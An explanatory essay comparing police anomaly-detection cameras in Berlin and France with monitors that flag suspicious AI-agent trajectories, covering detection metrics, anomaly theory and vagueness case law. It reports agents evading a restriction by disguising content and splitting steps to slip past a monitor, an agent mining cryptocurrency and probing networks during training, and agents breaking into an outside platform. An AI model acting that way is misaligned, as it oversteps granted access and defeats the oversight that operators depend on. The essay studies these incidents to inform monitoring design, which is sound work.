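# Flagging Unusual Behavior Without Defining Wrongdoing: Street Cameras and AI Monitors

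## What street cameras and AI monitors watch for

Automated behavior monitoring uses software to search a long record of what people or programs do and pick out the few moments a person should review. Much of this software looks for events the operator has listed in advance, such as a kick or a step into a closed area. Other systems have no such list, or a very loose one. Some of these flag anomalies, meaning behavior that is improbable relative to a baseline of past behavior, whether or not it is harmful. Others ask a general-purpose AI model whether anything in the record looks suspicious. Police forces now use or plan to use behavior-monitoring software in public squares, and companies use it to monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer largely on their own.

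### A person on a square, an agent in a folder

Thirty police cameras with such software went live on 28 October 2026 at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin roundabout built around a subway station. In *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, Schwarzbeck (2026) described the place on the day after the opening ceremony. About twenty people stood near a station entrance in the drizzle, others sat, and a man lay on a mattress on the pavement. A short scuffle broke out over a bag of medicines, but no police intervened, and Schwarzbeck could not tell why. The cameras may have missed it, or the software or the officer on duty may have rated it harmless. People on the square never learn whether the software has flagged them, or how they would have to behave to avoid it.

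It is not clear from outside what Berlin's software looks for. Schwarzbeck (2026) writes in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* that Berlin has no list of movements, while heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* says the software focuses on hitting, kicking and people who have fallen down.

For a different project, the protection of government buildings, the police have written down what should happen when a camera flags someone. Polizei Berlin's *Leistungsverzeichnis* (2026), a technical specification for bidders, became public after hackers broke into the city administration in August 2026, as Kurz (2026) reported in *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen*. The scenarios that should set off an alarm include long lingering or walking around "without cause". The document sets exact limits for an abandoned bag (larger than 30 centimeters, left for at least 30 seconds) but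 none for lingering.

The software might report a woman for lingering outside the Berlin town hall while she waits for a late friend. The alarm screen in the control room, which stays black in quiet periods, switches on and shows her with a colored box around her, along with the reason for the alarm in plain words, the camera, the zone and the time. Polizei Berlin wants all this on the screen within four seconds, with at least a minute of earlier footage ready to replay. An officer then has to acknowledge the alarm. So far nothing has happened to the woman, and she probably doesn't know that anyone is watching.

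In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks an AI coding agent to correct the date format on its invoices. The agent opens the invoice program and a failing test, then a settings folder, then a file with the passwords to the customer database. Correcting a date format doesn't seem to require passwords. A monitor that reads the agent's log gives the run a high score, attaches a two-line explanation and puts the case in a security team's queue. The log up to that point is consistent with the agent collecting passwords, but also with the test needing a database connection whose settings are in the same file.

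### From record to action

Each of these flags is one link in a chain of six: record, score, threshold, alert, reviewer, action.

The software at Kottbusser Tor analyzes video of the square. Schwarzbeck explains that it lays a stick figure over each person, expresses posture and movement as numbers, and also takes in the whole picture for context. An AI agent is built around a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, running in a loop. The model receives a task, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool (a command that opens a file, runs a program or sends a request) and reads the result, then continues reasoning and calling tools until it finishes. The full record of one run is called a trajectory, and it consists of the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Unlike street video, a trajectory can therefore include a written account of why the agent took a step, though that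 account may be wrong.

Software then turns the record into a score. The score may measure how closely a movement resembles a kick or how far a session departs from the baseline, or it may be an AI model's rating of how suspicious the behavior is. The monitoring service described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* scores in layers. Fast statistical models flag outliers in an agent's logs. A slower analysis of the flagged sessions assesses what the agent was doing and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. A further layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service combines this search for outliers with default detectors for a list of named threats, such as tool misuse and abuse of access rights.

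The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Lowering it catches more of what the operator wants to find but also raises more false alarms. Schwarzbeck says the software at Kottbusser Tor reports a scene when the probability that it is relevant to the police is sufficiently high, but he does not say how high.

An alert is a message to a reviewer, not yet a finding against anyone. Fraunhofer, a German applied-research organization, has a video system on trial in Mannheim and Hamburg. Markus Müller of Fraunhofer told Berlin's state parliament on 1 June 2026 that when the system raises an alert, a window pops up, perhaps with a chime, and directs the officer to "Kamera 42" (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll* [verbatim record], 2026). Google's alerts appear in the console where a company's security staff already handle other incidents.

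A person then reviews the alert. Euro Security reports that in Hamburg, staff in the local police station's guard room decide whether the situation is dangerous. According to Müller, the officer either dismisses the alert or sends a patrol. Berlin's police law bars official measures triggered by software alone, and the specification for the government buildings likewise requires an operator's confirmation. It also requires the contractor to retrain the software after the test phase, within the limits of the law, on alarms that operators marked as false, so the operators' judgments affect later scores.

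Police who act on what a street camera shows may check a person's identity or search them. Kottbusser Tor is in a zone where knives and other weapons are banned and police may check people without specific grounds. As Schwarzbeck points out, the officer at the screen therefore does not need to see an offense before sending a patrol. With an AI agent, the security team might end the run, cut off the agent's access or leave it alone. The response may also come later, because Google's analysis runs alongside the agent to avoid slowing it down. The agent may have finished with the password file long before anyone reads the alert.

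### Counting right and wrong alerts

Four counts describe how well such a chain sorts its cases. The counts below are invented examples for 10,000 scenes on a square or 10,000 agent runs.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all observed cases that are of the kind sought, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, here 20 of 9,900, or about 0.2 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 60 of 80, or 75 percent. The other 25 percent is the false-alert share. It is much higher than the false-positive rate because it divides the same 20 mistakes by the number of alerts rather than the number of harmless cases.

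Public documents do not always specify which of the two measures they use. Polizei Berlin asks for an average false-alarm rate of at most 25 percent but does not state 25 percent of what. At the hearing, Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association that opposes these projects, took it to mean that three out of four alarms should be real, as in the table, which is probably the intended reading. If the figure were a false-positive rate, it would permit 2,475 false alerts in the table instead of 20. Marx objected that getting three real alarms out of four requires a false-positive rate far below what current research achieves on real footage, because harmless scenes on a busy square heavily outnumber the rest.

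The specification also requires an overall detection accuracy of at least 95 percent. If accuracy here means the share of all cases sorted correctly, the requirement is weak, because software that never raised an alert would score 99 percent on the counts above.

A correct alert can still be useless. If the target includes people lying on the ground, an alert about the man on the mattress at Kottbusser Tor is correct every night, but the officer learns nothing from it after the first night. A useful alert gives somebody reason to act, and a system can have high precision yet produce few useful alerts.

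### An assumption from computer security

The idea that unusual behavior deserves a look is older than either kind of system. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the California research institute SRI International, described it in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987. She hypothesized that misuse of a computer shows up as abnormal use. In her model, software builds a statistical profile of each user from the computer's activity logs and reports departures from it. A thief with a stolen password might log in at an odd hour, or browse through folders when the account's owner would be writing programs. The software can report this behavior without knowing how the thief got in.

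SRI built a working version called IDES, which learned the habits of users and remote computers over time and detected deviations by both insiders and outsiders (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, *IDES*, 1988). *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the field, lists IDES as the first system to combine statistical and rule-based techniques in one application. Monitors for AI agents closely resemble this work because they also examine logs of computer activity. The coding agent's access to the password file is similar to the behavior Denning wanted to detect. Anomaly detection in video shares the assumption behind this work more than its methods.

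### The case for flagging without a definition

Operators and vendors rarely argue at length for leaving wrongdoing undefined. The argument below is a reconstruction based on the reasons they do give and the assumptions their designs require.

1. Some harms cannot be listed in advance.
2. Harmful behavior tends to be unusual.
3. Unusual behavior is scarce enough for people to review.
4. A reviewer can tell the harmful from the merely unusual.
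5. A flag alone costs the innocent little.

If all five hold, an operator does well to flag the unusual and leave the judgment about wrongdoing to whoever reads the alert.

Müller illustrated the first step, although he was defending a system with a listed target. His team trains its software only on kicking, hitting and choking. He told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that it would not react if someone walked through a shopping street with a rifle at the ready. The team wants to add weapons next, which would close that gap, but the software would still not react to anything nobody has thought of yet. Agents pose a further difficulty because the same act can be right in one task and wrong in another. A rule against opening password files would stop the agent in the invoice example, but it would also stop every agent whose job is to repair a database connection.

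Denning's hypothesis is the second step in its original setting. It lets an operator who cannot describe the harm look instead for rarity, which a computer can measure. The claim is only about a tendency, so a few common harms or many rare but harmless events would not refute it.

Guarding buildings occupies around 400 fully trained Berlin police officers, according to heise online, and the authorities' main aim with the new cameras is to relieve them. Google's service similarly uses a lightweight first layer to filter out much of the ordinary traffic before a more demanding analysis. Both arrangements save resources only if they leave few cases for further review.

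Müller again makes the best case for the last two steps. He compared his software to a colleague on patrol who taps an officer on the shoulder and asks whether something over there is interesting. The officer says no and walks on. He also compared it to a caller on the police emergency line, which receives tens of thousands of false reports that officers discard. Müller doubts that anyone can define an "atypical" movement and would not want his comparisons applied to a system that looks for such movements, but they fit that system too. If a trained reviewer can see at a glance that the woman outside the town hall is waiting for a friend, the reviewer's judgment makes up for the missing definition, and she loses very little if nothing happens to her beyond that glance.

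The argument depends on all five steps. If the first were false, a list would suffice and produce fewer surprises. If the second were false, the software would be searching for the wrong thing, however good its model of normal behavior. The other three concern what people can do with the alerts and how the alerts affect people, and the answers may well differ between a crowded square and a company's computer system. The following sections test the steps in both settings.

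## Why some systems leave wrongdoing undefined

The argument for leaving wrongdoing undefined is that some harms cannot be listed in advance. Operators still have to give the software something to look for. In practice they use a list, a learned baseline or the opinion of an open-ended judge, and many systems combine these.

### A list, a baseline or a judge

With a listed target, engineers build software that recognizes the listed events and ignores everything else. A learned-baseline detector uses records of past behavior to estimate how probable new behavior is, and it raises an alert when the probability is low enough. An open-ended judge is a general-purpose AI model that receives a record of behavior and a question about it, such as whether anything looks suspicious. The model receives no definition of what counts, so it relies on what it learned in training.

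A listed rule against opening password files would catch the coding agent that opened one while correcting the date format on invoices, but it would also catch any agent repairing the database connection. A baseline detector compares the run with earlier ones. If the failing test has needed the database for months, agents open that file daily and the detector does not flag it, even when an agent opens it for a bad reason. A judge assesses whether the instruction explains the step. It may get both the invoice and database cases right, but it may also accept a plausible excuse in the agent's own reasoning.

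Systems that use a baseline or a model as judge leave wrongdoing undefined only in a loose sense, because something still determines which behavior they flag. A baseline depends on what people happened to do in the square while the cameras were recording. A judge's decisions depend partly on the wording of the question and mostly on the model's training, which nobody can read as a text. A resident who objects to an alert can argue that lying on the ground does not belong on a police list, but it is much harder to contest an alert based on a low probability.

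### Loitering in Berlin, fire in France

According to heise online, Berlin's tender for guarding government buildings lists behaviors including climbing over fences, entering restricted areas and leaving objects unattended, as well as "loitering or walking around for no reason" and "repeated appearances". Two people watching the same footage would usually agree on whether someone climbed a fence, but they could not tell from it whether someone had a reason to stand there.

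In June 2026, Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club asked Berlin's state parliament how software should tell people who walk around without cause from people who are waiting for a bus. Someone running may be fleeing or may be about to miss that bus. In his view, the software would have to recognize meaning and intent rather than images, and no sensor for criminal intent exists.

Counting "repeated appearances" raises a different difficulty, because the software has to recognize the man at the door on Thursday as the man from Tuesday, and Berlin's police law prohibits automated biometric identification at a distance. Software might match a coat or a bag over an hour without using anyone's face, but it could hardly do so over several days. It would also have to account for the mail carrier and the town hall's staff, whose jobs bring them there repeatedly.

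The police probably have scouting in mind. Someone who plans to attack a building may come to look at it first, which involves only standing, walking and coming back. None of these acts is forbidden, so scouting is perhaps the hardest street harm to list. The tender's vague phrases seem to be an attempt to list it anyway.

The contractor still has to turn "for no reason" into software. It could set a time limit, say ten minutes, which would make loitering an ordinary entry on the list. It could also have the software learn how long people usually stay at that door, or it could ask an AI model. According to heise online, whoever programs the system largely makes this choice.

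Retraining on the officers' verdicts would then refine the result. Oliver Türpe, the Berlin police's chief digital officer, told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that officers must also record why they did or did not send a patrol. After a year, thousands of individual decisions would form an unwritten working definition of loitering without reason.

France took the opposite course when it legalized algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Olympic Games. The law of 19 May 2023 allows software to look only for events fixed beforehand, and a government decree of August 2023 names eight:

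- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle moving against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- too high a density of people
- an outbreak of fire

Half of these concern accidents at least as much as crime, and none requires the software to find a person suspicious. Some entries are open to interpretation, so someone has to decide how many people per square meter are too many and which zone is sensitive. After that, anyone can check an alert against the decision. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale that repeats the wording of the 2023 law limits the software to signaling the "predetermined events" it was programmed to detect and forbids any other output.

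The 2023 law called all this an experiment and set it to end in March 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a review by a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, Parliament renewed the experiment until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Games. The review also reports that a public-order law known as RIPOST extended it to 2030 in summer 2026, and that the Constitutional Council upheld almost all of that law. The article's heading in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) also refers to an extension, as well as a wider scope.

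The software previously ran at matches, concerts and festivals, usually for a few weeks. Now the authorities may also use it around buildings and public places that are "particularly exposed" to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Each authorization lasts up to three months, and the authorities may renew it for as long as the threat persists. A ministerial order will name the buildings. La Quadrature du Net expects a broad reading of "exposed", since officials have already found the required level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts. These changes affect where and for how long the software may run, but not what it may look for, so the rule for using it can be very broad even when the list of events it may detect is closed.

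Before the national law, French cities set their own targets. Marseille planned street-camera software to detect "abnormal" behavior. That is vaguer than anything in the Berlin tender, which at least specifies that the person is standing or walking.

### What a list leaves out

Markus Müller, who leads Fraunhofer's projects in Mannheim and Hamburg, objects to words like "abnormal" and doubts that anyone can define an atypical movement. He told Berlin's state parliament that his team compiles no statistics about normal movement. The team instead trains a neural network on real examples of the three kinds of assault on its list.

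Müller is right about his own system, but he overstated the general point later in the hearing when he said he could not see how to define odd behavior in a way a computer could use. A computer can use "improbable relative to this baseline" as a definition, though the police want to find danger, and improbability may or may not be a good guide to it.

Other speakers at the same hearing blurred the difference. Philipp Knopp, a social scientist at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the Hamburg trial, described Müller's software as detecting "so-called atypical movements". Asked about Warschauer Brücke, a crowded bridge that is also to get cameras, Berlin's police chief, Barbara Slowik Meisel, said she expected conspicuous behavior to show up even better there because so many people move the same way. That would be a sensible hope for a learned-baseline detector. For software that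 looks for punches, a dense crowd is mainly a problem because people block the camera's view of each other, and Müller conceded that his system does not catch everything in such places.

Hamburg officers told Knopp's team that the software sometimes flags a hug as a possible choke. Choking is on the list of behaviors to detect, but the software measures how closely a moving stick figure resembles its examples of choking. Knopp concluded that such systems create new categories of suspicion with no counterpart in criminal law. Listing the target behaviors does not guarantee that only those behaviors set off an alert.

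Müller's software would ignore the man with the rifle, which is an argument for a longer list but does not prove that lists cannot work. Müller would close the gap by having the software recognize the pose of someone holding a long gun at the hip or against the shoulder. He recalled the 2019 attack on the synagogue in Halle, where the gunman took a weapon from the trunk of his car and raised it, and said two people would still be alive if such a detector had been in front of the building. That is optimistic, since an alert would not have stopped the gunman and Müller himself estimates that a patrol takes one or two minutes to reach a crime hotspot.

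The French list includes weapons but not fights, so software built to the French decree should report the rifle but miss a punch, at least until somebody falls down. Fraunhofer's software would report the punch but miss the rifle. An operator could close both gaps by combining the lists. No list covers scouting, or anything nobody has thought of yet. For cameras on a public square, it is therefore true that some harms cannot be listed, but there are fewer of them than the rifle example suggests.

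### "Inconsistent with a user's intent"

The claim looks stronger for AI agents, because an agent can do almost anything a person can do at a keyboard, and most of it is harmful only in the wrong context. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a system that combines an open-ended judge with a set of labels. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the system worked in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, read the whole trajectory within 30 minutes of a session ending. It looked for behavior that appeared inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. It then gave each case a category and a severity level and alerted a team that could investigate.

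The top severity level is for rare and serious cases such as "coherent scheming", in which an agent steadily pursues a hidden aim of its own. No real conversation reached it in the first five months. Categories and levels like these help staff decide which case to open first and whom to call, but the company's rules and the phrase about the user's intent determine what counts as a case.

OpenAI's phrase "inconsistent with a user's intent" is what lawyers call a standard, like reasonable care, rather than a rule, like a speed limit. It tells the judge to compare the agent's actions with the user's intent, but leaves the comparison to the judge. This makes it better than "for no reason", because part of an agent's reason for acting is written down in the user's instruction, which is in the trajectory. The camera outside the Berlin town hall had no such record of the woman's reason for being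 there, which involved her late friend.

People rarely write down everything they intend. An employee who wants invoices fixed may say nothing about passwords. In one case reported by OpenAI, an agent met the error message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split its work into small steps so that no single step looked bad, before turning to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its developer prompt, the agent's standing instructions, had encouraged the attempt. The agent was pursuing the user's stated goal, if anything too persistently, so judging it by that goal alone would not have revealed the problem.

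IT Brief UK reports a general pattern in which the models are too willing to work around restrictions to do what the user asked, and says OpenAI had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task. So the phrase describes the most common kind of misconduct least well. It could cover these cases if it included wishes that users leave unsaid, such as wanting an agent to stop when it reaches a restriction, which most users probably do want. The monitoring model would then have to judge what a reasonable user would have wanted. When the user's own intent is bad, the phrase doesn't help, and the monitoring model has only the company's rules to go by.

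The same case shows why OpenAI might prefer a judge to a list of forbidden acts. A monitor that uses a list checks steps one at a time, and the agent had arranged its steps so that each would pass. A model that reads the whole run can detect the steps' combined effect. People can exploit the same weakness in lists used for street cameras. France publishes its list of eight events, so a pickpocket can find out that theft is not on it.

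When a system leaves wrongdoing undefined, nobody can say how much it misses. For a defined act such as a kick, Fraunhofer's team could stage a hundred in front of a camera and count how many the software reports. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases that trigger no alert, on open-ended real traffic. It can measure the rate where it defines the harm itself. In a test in which agents try to sabotage code changes, the monitor caught every attempt, but the company adds that the test is easier than real use in several respects. At the Berlin hearing, Marx asked the builders of police systems to publish how many alarms there should have been. Someone could find that number for kicks by counting them in the footage, but loitering without reason has no correct count.

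### Alerts about conduct nobody had listed

Two incidents from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether a general alert can detect behavior that no list of agent misconduct includes. *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes one of them. The team was training ROME, an AI agent for programming tasks, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

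According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which was separate from the training software. It flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected a misconfigured network control or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. None of this activity was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

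Nobody had listed cryptocurrency mining by a programming agent among the things that might go wrong in training. In that sense, the ROME case supports the claim that some harms cannot be listed. But the firewall was enforcing security policies, which are a kind of list. The people who wrote the policies presumably had intruders and careless administrators in mind, but they described effects on the network, and those effects were the same when an AI agent caused them. France's entry for outbreaks of fire works the same way, since the software doesn't need to know who started the fire or why. The ROME case is therefore better evidence for lists of effects than for having no list. As with Müller's rifle, conduct that had surprised everyone was later cataloged. The team went through its logs, sorted the problems it found into three groups and built training scenarios from them.

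The other incident took place at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's own technical account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an evaluation. The alert did not identify the conduct, so the people who responded had to work out what it was. They traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, which few people would have thought to write a rule against beforehand. The on-call staff then decided that the evaluation could continue.

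Both incidents support using alerts that do not depend on someone having foreseen the exact misconduct. But such incidents can make these alerts look more effective than they are, because people seldom hear about conduct that sets off no alert. Employee reports provide a small check on what OpenAI's monitor misses, though employees report only what they happen to see. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own and found others that might have gone unnoticed.

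### Vague offenses and vague alerts

People can read a list of forbidden acts and avoid them, which is an advantage unrelated to detection. American courts have long required criminal laws to give people this kind of notice, and the leading case involved people who were walking around without a reason the police found satisfactory.

In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the US Supreme Court heard the appeals of eight people convicted under a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance. The ordinance covered "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people "wandering or strolling around from place to place without any lawful purpose or object". One of the eight, Jimmy Lee Smith, was downtown with a companion on a weekday morning, waiting for a friend who was going to lend them a car so they could apply for jobs. It was cold and Smith had no jacket, so the two men walked up and down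 a two-block stretch while they waited. Shopkeepers grew wary and called the police. The officers found no weapons, but they arrested both men because they had no identification and the officers did not believe their story.

The Court unanimously struck down the ordinance because a law this vague encourages arbitrary arrests and does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote the opinion, called the idea that vagrancy laws nip crime in the bud too extravagant to deserve extended treatment. The Berlin police would presumably also cite crime prevention to defend an alert about a person who keeps returning to the town hall.

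The objection applies easily to Berlin, although American case law is not binding there. "Without any lawful purpose" means nearly the same as "for no reason". The woman waiting for her friend is in the same position as Smith and Henry were before the shopkeepers called the police.

Defenders of such systems can answer that an alert is not an offense. Nobody is jailed for lingering in front of a camera, so people don't need advance notice of how long they may stay. Under French law, in the wording repeated in the Assemblée nationale, the software's signals cannot "by themselves" justify any decision about an individual or any prosecution. Berlin's ban on measures triggered by software alone has a similar purpose. Müller's comparison with a colleague who taps an officer on the shoulder supports the same argument, since no legislature has ever tried to define what one officer may point out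 to another.

This answers the part of *Papachristou* that concerns notice, as long as the alert remains only an alert, but it does less to address arbitrariness. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance against loitering in the company of gang members. The ordinance defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose", and the police had to order people to leave before they could arrest anyone. The city argued that people broke the law only by disobeying the order, not by standing there. The Court still struck down the ordinance because it left too much to the judgment of the officer on the spot. An alert is milder than an order to leave, and the person concerned may never notice it. But it still directs an officer's attention, and when the target is vague, where that attention goes depends on the officer and the software.

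Under American law, police also need reasons to stop someone, not only to charge them with an offense. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), two officers in El Paso had stopped a man in an alley because he "looked suspicious", but could not say what was suspicious about him. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to stop him and demand his name. An officer acting on an alert for "lingering without cause" would be in much the same position unless the alert also included facts, for instance that the person had tried three locked doors. A reviewer can check a time, a place and a description of the movement, and a court can weigh them. The people who configure Berlin's software could include these details in the plain-language reason on the alarm screen.

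None of this protects an AI agent, which has no right to fair notice and cannot be jailed. Notice is useful to the operator, because an agent can follow clear instructions. After the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI rewrote the developer prompt that had encouraged the agent, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. A vague target can be temporary. When the monitor finds behavior nobody had listed, the company can address it in the instructions it gives to later agents.

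## What "unusual" means, and whether harm is unusual

Denning supposed that misuse shows up as abnormal use. How far it does depends on what counts as abnormal, and according to *When lookout sees crackle* (2026), a statistics paper on detection methods, no definition of an anomaly is broadly accepted.

Many researchers start from the definition in Hawkins (1980), a book on outliers. An outlier is an observation that deviates so much from the others "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". This definition fits the thief with a stolen password. The logins look odd because a different person is producing them, and the security team wants to know about that person.

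Software cannot observe the mechanism, so formal definitions use only the deviation. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) write p(x) for the probability density of normal behavior at x, where x describes one case in numbers, such as a person's speed and position. The density is high where normal cases are common and low where they are rare. An anomaly is any x with p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. For a score that rises as behavior gets more unusual, software can use −log p(x), which *When lookout sees crackle* calls the "surprisal".

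Low density can have several causes. Ruff and colleagues imagine a baseline made up of cats. A dog has low density because it isn't a cat. A rare breed of cat also has low density, as does a new breed that the baseline doesn't yet include. Some researchers have separate words for these cases, but Ruff and colleagues call them all anomalies because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. On a company's computers, the equivalents might be a thief using an employee's account, the employee working through the night before a deadline, and the employee in the first week of a new job. All three may get high scores, but only the thief is the kind of different mechanism the security team is looking for.

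### A moment, a setting or a sequence

A point anomaly is a single case that is improbable on its own. Examples include a man walking through a shopping street with a rifle at the ready and an AI agent's command to delete a company's entire customer database.

A contextual anomaly is improbable only in its setting. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an average daily temperature below freezing, which is ordinary in Antarctica but not in the Amazon rainforest. Similarly, a dense crowd at a subway entrance is ordinary at eight in the morning but odd at four. The agent that opened the password file while correcting the date format on invoices is another example, since opening that file is routine in a database repair. To find such cases, software has to estimate p(x | t), the probability density of an observation x given its context t, and someone has to decide what t includes.

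A collective anomaly is a set of cases that are ordinary one by one but improbable together. Examples include scouting a building, on the street, and the run in which OpenAI's agent split its workaround for a restriction into small steps, in a trajectory.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested how much these differences matter for agents by having a language model insert one to three wrong steps into lists of sensible ones. In a task about a phone contract, for instance, the agent checks roaming charges, adds international calling and then needlessly searches for new apps to download. Three detectors averaged all the steps into one point and looked for outliers. The best reached an F1 score of only 0.69, where F1 combines precision with the share of anomalies found and 1 is perfect. Comparing the steps with the task raised the score to about 0.82, and a model that also learned the usual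 order of steps reached 0.92. These scores measure how well software finds steps that are out of place. They don't measure how well it finds harm, since such steps can be harmless, as the search for apps is.

### Compared with whom, when and by what

Riding a bicycle across campus is an anomaly in a widely used set of test videos from the University of California, San Diego. The test videos also include a few people in wheelchairs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Video Anomaly Event Detection* that cycling is an anomaly only because the training footage contains no cyclists. If the training footage had come from a bike path, pedestrians would have been unusual instead.

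Whether something is unusual depends as much on the period used for comparison as on the place. The man on the mattress at Kottbusser Tor might be unusual compared with the week before he arrived, but not compared with a month in which he slept there every night.

Finally, the software can compare only what it records. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without permission, paired such an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and opened connections in the same pattern. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector that didn't record the service had to flag both or neither. A detector that did record it could flag the agent alone, but this established only that an agent was running. The paper treats permission as a matter of "identity and policy, not of behaviour", so a better model of behavior would not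 reveal it.

### No neutral description

An operator cannot avoid these choices by recording everything and letting the software work out who is different. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed why in 1969. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another.

Suppose software records whether each person outside the Berlin town hall is standing still and whether they have a bag. That gives four kinds of person. If any set of these kinds counts as a property, including contrived ones such as "standing still or carrying a bag, but not both", there are 16 properties, counting the one that everybody has and the one that nobody has. Any two kinds of person share 4 properties and both lack another 4, so they agree on exactly 8 of the 16. Someone standing with a bag is therefore just as similar to someone walking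 without one as to someone standing without one. Recording more facts adds properties, but any two kinds still agree on half of them, so nobody stands out unless some properties count for more than others.

The theorem shows that someone has to judge which properties matter. An engineer would make that judgment by leaving out the contrived ones.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for measurements on a continuous scale, which cases are anomalies depends on how someone chose to write the measurements down. This is true even if the software has the exact density of the data, with no estimation error.

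For example, let x be the speed of each person crossing a square, as a share of the highest speed, and suppose the speeds are uniform between 0 and 1. The density of x is then 1 everywhere. A slow walker at x = 0.1 and a runner at x = 0.9 are equally dense, and neither is an anomaly. Another engineer prefers to store the energy of the movement, which grows with the square of speed, and so records y = x². This keeps all the information, because anyone can recover x by taking the square root. The density changes, however. To find it, divide the density of x by the rate at which y changes with x, which is 2x:

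p(y) = 1 / (2x)

The density is 5 for the walker and about 0.56 for the runner, a ninefold difference, because squaring compresses the low end of the scale and stretches the high end. The 1 percent of people with speeds between 0.10 and 0.11 now fall in an interval 0.0021 wide, while the 1 percent between 0.90 and 0.91 fall in one 0.0181 wide. If the software flags anyone at a density below 0.6, it flags nobody when it stores speed but the fastest sixth of the same people when it stores energy.

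Le Lan and Dinh proved that for practically any ranking of cases from most to least normal, some reversible re-description of the data gives densities in exactly that order. If each case has two or more measurements, a re-description can also swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

An agent's log consists mostly of separate events. Changing a scale does not alter the probability of an event, but the choice of categories can change how rare it appears, as Le Lan and Dinh note. If a monitor records the coding agent's step as "read a file", the step is one of the most common an agent takes. If it records "read a file of passwords during a formatting task", the step may be the first of its kind in a year. If it records the full file path and the exact time, every step by every agent is unique, so rarity no longer distinguishes one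 step from another.

An engineer who chooses to record both passwords and the task already suspects that the combination matters, so choosing features brings back part of the definition of wrongdoing that the operator left out. That part is smaller than a list would require, because the engineer only has to decide what is relevant, not which uses of a password file are wrong. It is also harder to see, because few people outside a project will ever learn whether its software stores speed or energy, while anyone can read France's eight events in a decree.

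### Rare, forbidden and harmful

"Unusual" can suggest that behavior is rare, unexpected, norm-breaking and harmful all at once. Rare behavior makes up a small share of the record. Unexpected behavior is improbable given what the observer knows at the time. New Year's Eve fireworks, for example, are rare but expected. Norm-breaking behavior violates a rule or custom. Crossing an empty street on a red light does this, though it is common and mostly harmless. Harmful behavior leaves someone worse off, whether or not a rule forbids it. An anomaly can be rare or unexpected, depending on how much context the baseline includes, but it need not break a norm or do harm.

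Gates and Taylor (2006) argue in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* that security researchers have often conflated these ideas. Denning assumed that attacks are abnormal. Later researchers also assumed that attacks are rare and that abnormal activity is malicious. The last assumption is the converse of Denning's and does not follow from it. Gates and Taylor allow that Denning may have been right about a single computer in 1987, but they doubt that any of these assumptions holds for networks.

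Gates and Taylor give evidence that attacks can be common and that anomalies can be harmless. On one arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. This produced about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If scanning counts as an attack, attacks were the most common activity on that network. Gates and Taylor suggest, perhaps not quite seriously, using anomaly detection to pick out the legitimate traffic. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network found anomalies caused by a faulty device, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, among other things, but none caused by an attacker.

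Harm and rarity can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | A man with a rifle in a shopping street; an agent mining cryptocurrency during training | A cyclist where the baseline has only pedestrians; an agent finding a new proof |
| Common | Drivers speeding on a road where most people speed; agents copying a teammate's cheat | Someone waiting for a friend; an agent running a test |

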